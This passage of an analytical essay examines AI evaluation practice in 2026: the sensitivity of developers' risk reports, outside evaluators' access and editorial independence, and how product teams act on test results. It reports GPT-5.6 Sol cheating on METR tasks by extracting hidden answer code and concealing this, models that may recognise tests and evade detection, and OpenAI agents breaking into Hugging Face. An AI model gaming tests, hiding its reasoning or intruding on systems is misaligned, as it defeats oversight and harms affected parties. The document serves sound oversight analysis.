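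Combining partial arguments is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons, but these four arguments may share a weakness. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in those models, and it relied on similar assessments to look for it.

So it matters how sensitive the assessment is, meaning how likely it is to catch a misaligned model. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned and the assessment never flags an aligned model. If it catches 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%, so the company learns very little from it.

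Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. In March, METR (2026) questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's assessment in its review of the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This admission is honest, but readers can't tell from it how far to discount a clean result.

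### What has improved since 2025

The best evidence of progress is how much Anthropic now discloses against its own interest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the 186-page document, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses other admissions. Anthropic had put the models' written reasoning under pressure from graders during training, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. It had also let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions.

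No system card in the spring 2025 comparison argued for a release in numbered claims that a critic could challenge one at a time. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts Anthropic's long reports and model cards among the costly things it does for safety. They surely are costly, and they give critics a lot of material, but METR's reviews show that a long report can still make a weak argument.

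Developers' recommendations have also moved closer to the STREAM criteria. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It advised evaluators to report statistical uncertainty and record their test settings, and warned that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can change a result.

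Other problems have persisted, and one has become worse. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, described a test of whether the model could time harmful actions to avoid detection. Anthropic acknowledged that it had less confidence in the result because it had drawn out the model's ability poorly, and it had no other test. In two conditions of another test, Opus 4.6 was worse than its predecessor at secretly completing a harmful task. Anthropic was confident that this decline was real but, as Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), didn't explain why. OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 tests in November had a similar gap in explaining the model's lapses in honesty.

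Tests are increasingly too easy for the best models. These models now do so well on Anthropic's tasks for measuring automated research that the results can no longer rule out much. Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. In 2025, developers often didn't say what score they would consider dangerous. By August 2026, publishing that score wouldn't have helped much, at least for this risk. More of the case for the rating rested on surveys, estimates and expert judgement, which are harder for outsiders to check.

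Anthropic has also made most of this progress. METR has published five reviews of companies' risk reports since October 2025, all covering Anthropic's reports, so we know much more about the flaws in those reports than in other companies' reports.

### A poor report or a poor decision?

Executives can make a good decision and publish a poor report on it. They may have seen results that the company withheld because publishing them would help an attacker or a competitor. A reader who finds a gap in the published argument therefore can't conclude that the executives' own reasoning had the same gap.

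The evidence that companies withhold is not always reassuring, though people who defend them in this way tend to assume it is. In October 2026, METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the safeguards, even though METR and Anthropic agreed about the overall risk.

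Decision-makers can also lack evidence. Nobody inside Anthropic noticed the gap in its classifiers for eleven months, so nobody there could take it into account. Even full disclosure of what the executives knew would not have revealed it to outsiders.

Withheld evidence was even more important in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a related study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. With a range that wide, honest analysts could easily disagree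 about whether a model had crossed a threshold for accelerating research.

Readers can't settle the matter for themselves, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would reveal commercial secrets and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was measuring, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its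 research.

A good report can also accompany a poor decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Robinson wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" and blamed their culture. Robinson didn't name a test result that executives had ignored, so the statement isn't evidence about any one release. But few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI published with how it behaved, and Robinson evidently didn't think publishing the reports was enough.

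McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy for evidence that is too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the missing details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. For a biology test, the third party might confirm that the testers used strong prompts and that the unpublished questions cover the difficult steps. This would work well for specific facts but less well for an overall judgement about risk, because readers would be trusting the third party instead of the developer, still without seeing the reasoning.

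## How much say do outside evaluators have?

An outside evaluator can vouch for evidence that a developer doesn't publish, but only on terms the developer accepts. To influence a release, the evaluator also needs enough time before the launch, freedom to publish, and someone who has a duty to respond to the findings. During 2026, evaluators gained much better access to models and internal information, and some gained more freedom to publish. They made little progress in getting anyone to take on a duty to respond, and OpenAI and Anthropic still decide for themselves whether an outside evaluator's finding should delay a launch.

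### What different kinds of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | Also retrain the model on new data, and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings |
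| Information from the developer | Broad topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the filters work | Also a detailed account of how the developer tested the model | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What an evaluator can conclude | Whether the model has obvious problems | More reliably, how much the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack | Most accurately, whether the model has hidden abilities and whether the developer's own results hold up |

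Rare behaviour is easy to miss at Level 1. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. At Level 2 the evaluator can read the probability of that word directly.

The methods available at Level 3 have uncovered harmful behaviour in openly available models that ordinary prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for cases where the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation. But when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 access on a closed model. A developer that based a release decision on an outside evaluation would therefore have been relying on weaker access than they recommend. They think companies could already offer Level 2 without much risk.

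Evaluators have often had too little time as well. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't build a new one or repeat one that went wrong. They also have little time to read any internal documents the developer shares. One drawback of longer testing is that the developer has more time to change the model before release.

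Developers have some good reasons to limit access. The probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal its size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

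### From informal pilots to partnerships

Outside testing was much more casual in 2024. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critique from that year, quotes Google as saying that some outside groups tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro full time and others for one to three days a week. The critique also paraphrases someone at an AI company who called external evaluators "very slow" and thought the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. That may well have been true, since the company's staff knew the model and had unlimited access to it. But a company that thinks this has little reason to wait for an outsider's result.

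METR didn't claim to be an auditor. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. That year the US and UK government institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their involvement gave outside testing official standing but didn't give the testers any power over the launch.

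Since then METR has worked with the two companies regularly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on specific models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. METR takes no money from the two companies, so they can't threaten to stop paying it, but they could stop cooperating.

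### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came from a broader partnership. METR tested the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' raw reasoning, and saw private information such as how staff used them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose.

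The Frontier Risk Report was not tied to any launch. METR did the work in February and March, when the companies were already using the models internally. The report could still have led them to improve their safeguards, since METR warned of small rogue deployments. If the private reports prompted any fixes, the companies have not publicized them much. Two months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so whatever OpenAI did in response to the warning was not enough.

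METR's tests of the companies' monitoring systems seem more likely to change a safeguard. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, and that another, with a colleague from Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company can repair a monitor without delaying a launch or admitting that a model is dangerous, so it loses little by acting on these findings.

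Outsiders can also influence how a developer tests its own model. In 2025 METR made recommendations about the experiments OpenAI was using to assess gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and later published an account of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Advice was useful at that stage because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated

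In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. This is Level 1 access to the model in Charnock and colleagues' proposed taxonomy. OpenAI also updated its answers to some of the questions METR had asked for the Frontier Risk Report.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

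The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

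METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a reasonable judgement, but the outside evaluator's main conclusion depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

Under the terms of the evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If METR had concluded from OpenAI's private scores that the model was dangerous, it might have been unable to publish that conclusion. METR pointed out this right itself, and told readers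 not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and had told METR about internal incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But a worse tendency might be harder to see. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The new model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. METR acknowledged a similar problem and said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't settle this, because evaluators don't get deep enough access to the developer's internal systems.

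Nothing public suggests that METR's findings changed the release. METR published its summary on June 26, the day OpenAI began offering the model to a group that R&D World describes as OpenAI's own "trusted partners". OpenAI had limited the launch at the government's request. It had also found much of the misbehaviour itself already. When OpenAI replayed its employees' real programming tasks with the model, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 of them. OpenAI's system card advised users to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks.

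### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5 (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only the removal of confidential information.

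The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, which could discourage an employee from telling an evaluator about a problem. They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder for the same experts to compare companies. On October 14 METR proposed terms that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

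Safety evidence is especially hard to separate from trade secrets when it concerns how fast a company's AI is improving. For example, a chart showing that a new training method doubled a model's abilities in a month would be important evidence of risk, but it would also be valuable to a competitor.

A developer can influence a report without removing anything. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some non-public information, and METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they admitted that the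 risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents had affected their judgement about what to write and redact.

This is unusually frank, and the concern was sensible. If METR had written the harshest report the evidence could support, the next company to have an accident might have kept outsiders away. But the same concern means a company can soften a report even without a legal right to edit it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

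The companies also choose who evaluates them. The September White House accord commits them to using independent evaluators but does not set out how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Evaluators have tried to make refusal easier by agreeing on standards. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what the evaluator is testing. SecureBio helped write it and has published the rules it follows to comply. Under these rules, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and discloses which versions of a model it tested and whether its access was good enough. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information,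 but not to hide an unfavourable result. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

A common standard helps an evaluator in negotiations, because the evaluator can say that every member of the forum insists on the same terms. This works only if the developer can't easily find a less demanding evaluator.

### Anthropic's three tiers

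On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company.

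Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

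METR is in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it has tested models for years and had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. In October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

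The lowest tier is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rules, which say developers have no authority to conceal unfavourable findings. A company that must approve a report can block such findings by withholding approval. Perhaps Anthropic uses its approval only to protect secrets, or perhaps SecureBio doesn't count the review of a chapter as a model assessment, which its rules cover. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That is a natural way to build trust with a new partner, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company whose report it is judging.

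The timing also limits what SecureBio can influence. It was reviewing the August report in October, when Anthropic's executives had probably already made any decision based on it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, criticizes the company for disclosing no independent assessment of the non-public evidence on that model's chemical and biological risk. It argues that Anthropic should arrange one for every major release, especially because the company's own judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

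METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's redactions to the study of the company's research speed-up covered more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing a secret.

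This is better than the June agreement with OpenAI, under which the company could have blocked a conclusion. Readers now get METR's opinion and know that much of its basis is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have disagreed with METR about the same evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety assumes that companies make standard claims and that there are settled ways to check them. Neither is true yet for the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers can't develop those standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

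Better access may have contributed to one change at Anthropic. When the company limited its staff's use of a frontier model in late 2026, it also strengthened its monitoring, which METR had criticised in October. METR's criticism may have added pressure, but it drew on Anthropic's own internal report, so the company could have acted without it.

### Government testers

AISI and CAISI have had unusually good access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic shared several versions of their filters with them, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. This information lets testers target the weakest part of a filter instead of guessing where it is. Charnock and colleagues cite both companies' accounts of this work, including Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, as examples of outside results helping developers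 improve safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and fixing a flaw with a government's help is good publicity. Still, it is plausible that outside tests change filters more often than launch dates, because a tester who gets past a filter can show the developer exactly how, and the developer can then try the same attack on the repaired version. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is harder to check.

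Access to models remains voluntary in Britain, and an evaluator that a company can turn away has little influence over that company's release, however good its tests are. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. This raised fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

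The US government has much more power, and it used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. But the White House has not published the framework under which it reviews new models, so outsiders can't tell which test results would lead the government to hold one back. Hashim argues in *A secret AI framework won't work* that if outside experts could read the framework, they could improve it and help check whether officials follow it. The Foundation for American Innovation has filed freedom of information requests for the framework, and a group of Democratic senators has demanded access.

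### Publishing a finding and stopping a release

METR can now publish a conclusion that an Anthropic model is dangerous, but Anthropic could still legally release the model afterwards. In response to the report, customers might choose another supplier, employees might object, or a regulator might open an investigation. Any of these could influence the next launch, but they are slow and depend on people believing a report that may leave out most of its evidence.

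The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, lists three purposes for outside evaluation: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. A company can get all three and still decide alone whether to launch, and the companies have never described outside evaluation as a way to hand over that decision.

There is a reasonable case against giving evaluators a veto. They can be wrong, and in June METR could not say whether GPT-5.6's time horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270 hours. METR also answers to its donors and its own board, not to voters. As long as companies choose their evaluators, a veto would give them a strong reason to choose lenient ones. But executives with billions of dollars depending on a launch are not neutral either.

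A more modest power would be the right to a response. Before a launch, the executive responsible would have to answer the evaluator's main findings in writing and explain why the release should go ahead anyway. The company could still make a bad decision, but it would have to read the report first. The evaluator would need to finish in time and have the right to publish both the findings and the reply. A government would probably have to require this, because a company that adopted the rule voluntarily could drop it when it became inconvenient before a launch.

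## Do companies that build products on AI models act on evaluation results?

After a developer releases a model, other companies decide whether to build it into their own products, for example to write up doctors' conversations with patients or to answer staff questions about sick pay. Interviews and surveys from 2024 to 2026 suggest that these companies readily use tests to choose between models but are much less sure what to do when the finished product scores badly.

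### What a product team can test and change

A product team tests a whole system, which includes the model, the written instructions it receives (the prompt), a search tool that finds relevant documents, the interface, and the permissions that limit what the system can do. If the results are bad, the team can usually change everything except the model, whereas a developer testing its own model can retrain it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents that companies were using or piloting. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, and 14 used models without further training.

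If the product does badly, the team can rewrite the prompt, switch to another model, add a human check, or abandon the product. It may have to decide again when its supplier updates the model. One team in the study kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break a working product.

The developer's test results aren't enough to settle these decisions. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) points out that a product's access controls can make a model's failure harmless, while its design can create dangers that no test of the model covered. For example, a security assistant could accurately summarise the scans it ran without having scanned the company's most important machines. The software around the model also affects how well it works. In *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus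 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 inside Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 inside OpenAI's Codex.

### How nineteen practitioners evaluate

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers, designers, data scientists, researchers and others who worked on products built on language models. Their organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. The products included tools for clinical documentation and legal research, voice controls for cars, and a creative writing assistant. Van der Maden and colleagues identified ten evaluation practices from the interviews.

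| Practice | What it involves | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe checks" | Trying the product informally to see how it feels | 12 |
| User feedback | Collecting ratings, or watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert review | Going back repeatedly to specialists, such as lawyers for legal answers | 15 |
| Automated tests | Computing standard scores, or using another model as a judge | 13 |
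| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague goal such as "engaging" into something a team can check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking scores that the team can act on or explain to colleagues | 14 |
| Building reusable methods | Replacing one-off checks with a regular procedure | 11 |
| Agreeing on goals | Holding workshops to settle what everyone means by "good" | 13 |
| Documenting | Recording methods and the reasons for them | 6 |
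| Arguing for evaluation | Winning time and money for it inside the company | 10 |

People still do most of the judging. User ratings are easy to collect but often uninformative. A participant who worked on legal research said that an answer can be wrong in many ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Watching users can be more useful. In one company's sessions, a user was delighted by something the product did that the engineers considered a bug.

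Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to products that often have no single right answer. The argument is persuasive for products like the writing assistant, whose designer scored lines of dialogue in a spreadsheet but still went by whether they sounded like the character. It is less persuasive for rare, serious errors. A participant in healthcare warned that one wrong word can negate the rest of a clinical report, and trying the product for an afternoon won't reliably reveal an error that occurs once in 1,000 reports.

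Some of this evaluation was for people inside the company. One participant needed "data backed cases" to keep a project funded, and said that early tests with users mattered only as far as they advanced the project. The team's use of the evidence was close to symbolic, but the managers who controlled the funding may have based their decisions on it.

Some participants used public leaderboards to narrow down candidate models, but none ran a broad set of public benchmarks to evaluate a product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their own context. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had found a similarly limited role for benchmarks in 19 interviews in the United States. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment. Product teams often considered even the benchmarks they had built themselves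 inadequate for important decisions.

A public benchmark can therefore inform a company's choice of model, since a different score might have put a different model on the shortlist. The final choice depends more on the company's own trials. In the cases Pan and colleagues studied, engineers tried the most powerful models available to them and picked one based on how well it worked in their product.

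### A groundedness score of 0.5

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap" and trace it to two causes.

Evaluation results are often ambiguous about what to change. One team asked a variety of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism, but it wasn't clear whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the whole structure of the conversation.

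The other cause is that a precise result may not show which component failed. For example, groundedness measures how far a product's answers rest on the documents supplied to it. Suppose a chatbot that answers questions from a staff handbook scores 0.5, meaning that only half of its answers rest on the handbook. The search tool may have found the wrong pages, the model may have ignored the right ones, or the prompt may encourage the model to guess when the handbook doesn't cover a question. If another model did the scoring, it may have marked good answers as bad. Each of these faults could produce the same score but needs a different repair.

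One participant asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. "We're collecting data without a plan for what we're going to do with it," the participant said. The team had chosen groundedness partly because it was the measure colleagues objected to least.

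These developers might not know how to raise the score because faults are hard to trace, but that doesn't explain why nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product. A company can stop a launch without knowing which component is to blame. To do that, it needs a rule, such as keeping the chatbot in testing until it scores 0.8, and someone with the authority to enforce it. Unless it has both, even a perfectly accurate score won't help it decide whether to launch.

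Van der Maden and colleagues mostly discuss the gap as an obstacle to improving products, so their figure of 17 out of 19 is not the share of companies that would launch regardless of test results. Some participants did describe such launches, though. One said that some teams launch without evaluating at all. Another described how colleagues react when a problem turns up late in development: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

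### What the more successful teams did

Van der Maden and colleagues draw three strategies from the teams that coped better, along with earlier research.

1. **Plan the evaluation while designing the product.** For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could adjust. One participant's team linked every test to a specific requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.
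2. **Keep interpreting results throughout development.** The team holds a short weekly meeting, records what it changed and why, and asks experts to explain what is wrong with an answer instead of just marking it wrong.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** The team alters only the prompt, for instance, measures the effect, and then decides whether to keep the change.

The third strategy, changing one component at a time, takes few runs. If a product has six components and the team has two versions of each, it can test the original and each single change in seven runs, whereas testing every combination would take 64. But the team can miss a fault caused by a combination of components, and one participant complained that the fault could lie in a combination of six things.

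Small improvements are also hard to distinguish from chance. On a test of 50 questions, a rise from 50% to 60% after a prompt change may be due to chance alone. Using the same questions before and after the change helps, but a team may still need several hundred questions.

The evidence for all three strategies is what participants said about their own work. One team reported that keeping its evaluation records had saved it weeks, but nobody has compared teams that use these strategies with teams that don't. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so they may have reached people who care more than most about evaluation and missed companies that have given up on it.

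### Staged releases at Microsoft

Large companies have more resources for evaluation, but their staff report many of the same problems. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people on Microsoft's product teams and then surveyed its developers. Of those who answered about language models, 76.6% reported manual effort as a challenge. (Van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.) Two-thirds had found evaluations that use a language model to be unreliable, and half saw a large gap between scores in testing and measurements from real use.

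Every Microsoft team in the interviews also released new features in stages, first to colleagues and then to wider groups of users, which makes it easier to act on a bad result. One team discovered at an early stage that its feature was buggy and "not good". A team in this position can halt or reverse the release before finding the cause, which avoids much of the results-actionability gap. But some users still encounter the fault before the team responds, so staged release suits a slide generator better than a product that could give someone the wrong dose of a drug.

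The other procedure is compulsory approval by Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, which a team must get before it releases any feature that uses a language model, and again after a major change such as a switch to a new model. Test results therefore go to people who can block a release. But Nahar and colleagues don't report how often the board has refused approval, so we can't tell whether it changes many releases or mostly checks that teams have done the paperwork.

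The survey went to 12,878 people by email, but only 332 responded, and only 182 of those responses were usable for questions about language models. The people who replied may have been unusually interested or frustrated. All of them worked for one company, which had specialist evaluation staff and tools that a start-up couldn't match.

### Start-ups and agents

From December 2025 to January 2026, Lu and colleagues surveyed smaller companies that make AI products. They invited 50, and 27 replied.

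| Answer | Companies (of 27) |
|---|---|
| No explicit evaluation criteria | 7 (25.9%) |
| A few model examples that staff check by hand | 9 (33.3%) |
| Structured test data with automated evaluation | 3 (11.1%) |
| Low confidence that an update improves the product | 17 (63.0%) |
| No confidence that an update improves the product | 2 (7.4%) |
| Developers do the testing as a side task | 19 (70.4%) |

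A company that can't tell whether an update helped has little basis for choosing between the old version and the new one, so it presumably goes by instinct or by how recent the model is.

All 27 companies had links to a start-up accelerator, and eight were still testing an idea or running an internal pilot, so some had few customers to protect. Even if the companies had been a random sample, the true share with low confidence could be anywhere from about 44% to 79%. The survey also seems to have combined confidence and evaluation practice in one question, pairing high confidence with an established evaluation system and low confidence with the lack of one, so it can't show that better evaluation makes companies more confident. Lu and colleagues also had some reason to emphasise the problem, because they used the results to argue for their own method of building tests.

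Pan and colleagues found that some products reach the market despite weak measurement. Fifteen of the 20 teams they studied had no set of test tasks with known answers. In their separate survey of 86 systems in use or on trial, 74% of those who answered the question about evaluation methods relied on people to check the output. Many teams dealt with the uncertainty by limiting what the agent could do. About two-thirds of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the software.

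This is a sensible response to not knowing how often a product fails, since a person can catch some of the mistakes and the rest do less damage. It also means that doubts about reliability can affect a product's design even if no particular score did, which is a kind of conceptual use.

The study can't show how often bad results stop a product, because Pan and colleagues analysed only systems that had reached a pilot or full use, not those that companies had abandoned after poor tests. They recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

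### Giving every metric a job

Some companies, unlike the start-ups, have more metrics than anyone can interpret. One Microsoft interviewee had invented a metric that scored answers on ten dimensions and then combined the ten scores into one. Product teams don't have the academic incentive to publish new tests, but they still accumulate them because each newly discovered failure seems to deserve its own test.

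More metrics also mean more false alarms. If a team tracks 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of signalling a problem when nothing is wrong, a good update has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A team that wants to launch can dismiss the bad scores as noise, and it will probably find a few good ones to present.

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that each metric should have a clear role in decisions. Its writers include people from Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. One test might be meant to help engineers fix a coding agent's weakness at a particular kind of debugging. Whether that weakness should also block a launch depends on how often users would run into it and how much harm it would do. Another test might be a guardrail, which can block a launch over a rare but damaging failure even if the product has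 improved on average.

The group disagreed about how to control the number of metrics. Some members wanted better infrastructure for running and inspecting many evaluations, while others wanted to measure how closely each metric tracks long-term goals such as revenue and keeping users. The second approach would remove many unnecessary metrics, but it could also remove a test for a harm that doesn't drive customers away, such as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o, which users liked at first.

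Palia and colleagues at Microsoft made a more detailed proposal the same month. A team would write a record linking one version of a product and one claim about it to one decision. For the handbook chatbot, the claim might be that its answers about sick pay are based on the current rules, and the decision might be whether to open it to all staff. Reviewers would then judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved. The record would name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty and list the changes that would require a new test.

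This would have required an answer to the question about a score of 0.5, at least on paper. Palia and colleagues recognise that it could become "compliance theater" if companies reward staff for completing the form instead of reasoning well. Neither proposal has been tested. Chou and colleagues based theirs on a roundtable and their own experience, while Palia and colleagues used experience, earlier research and twelve illustrative products.

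### Defining the context first

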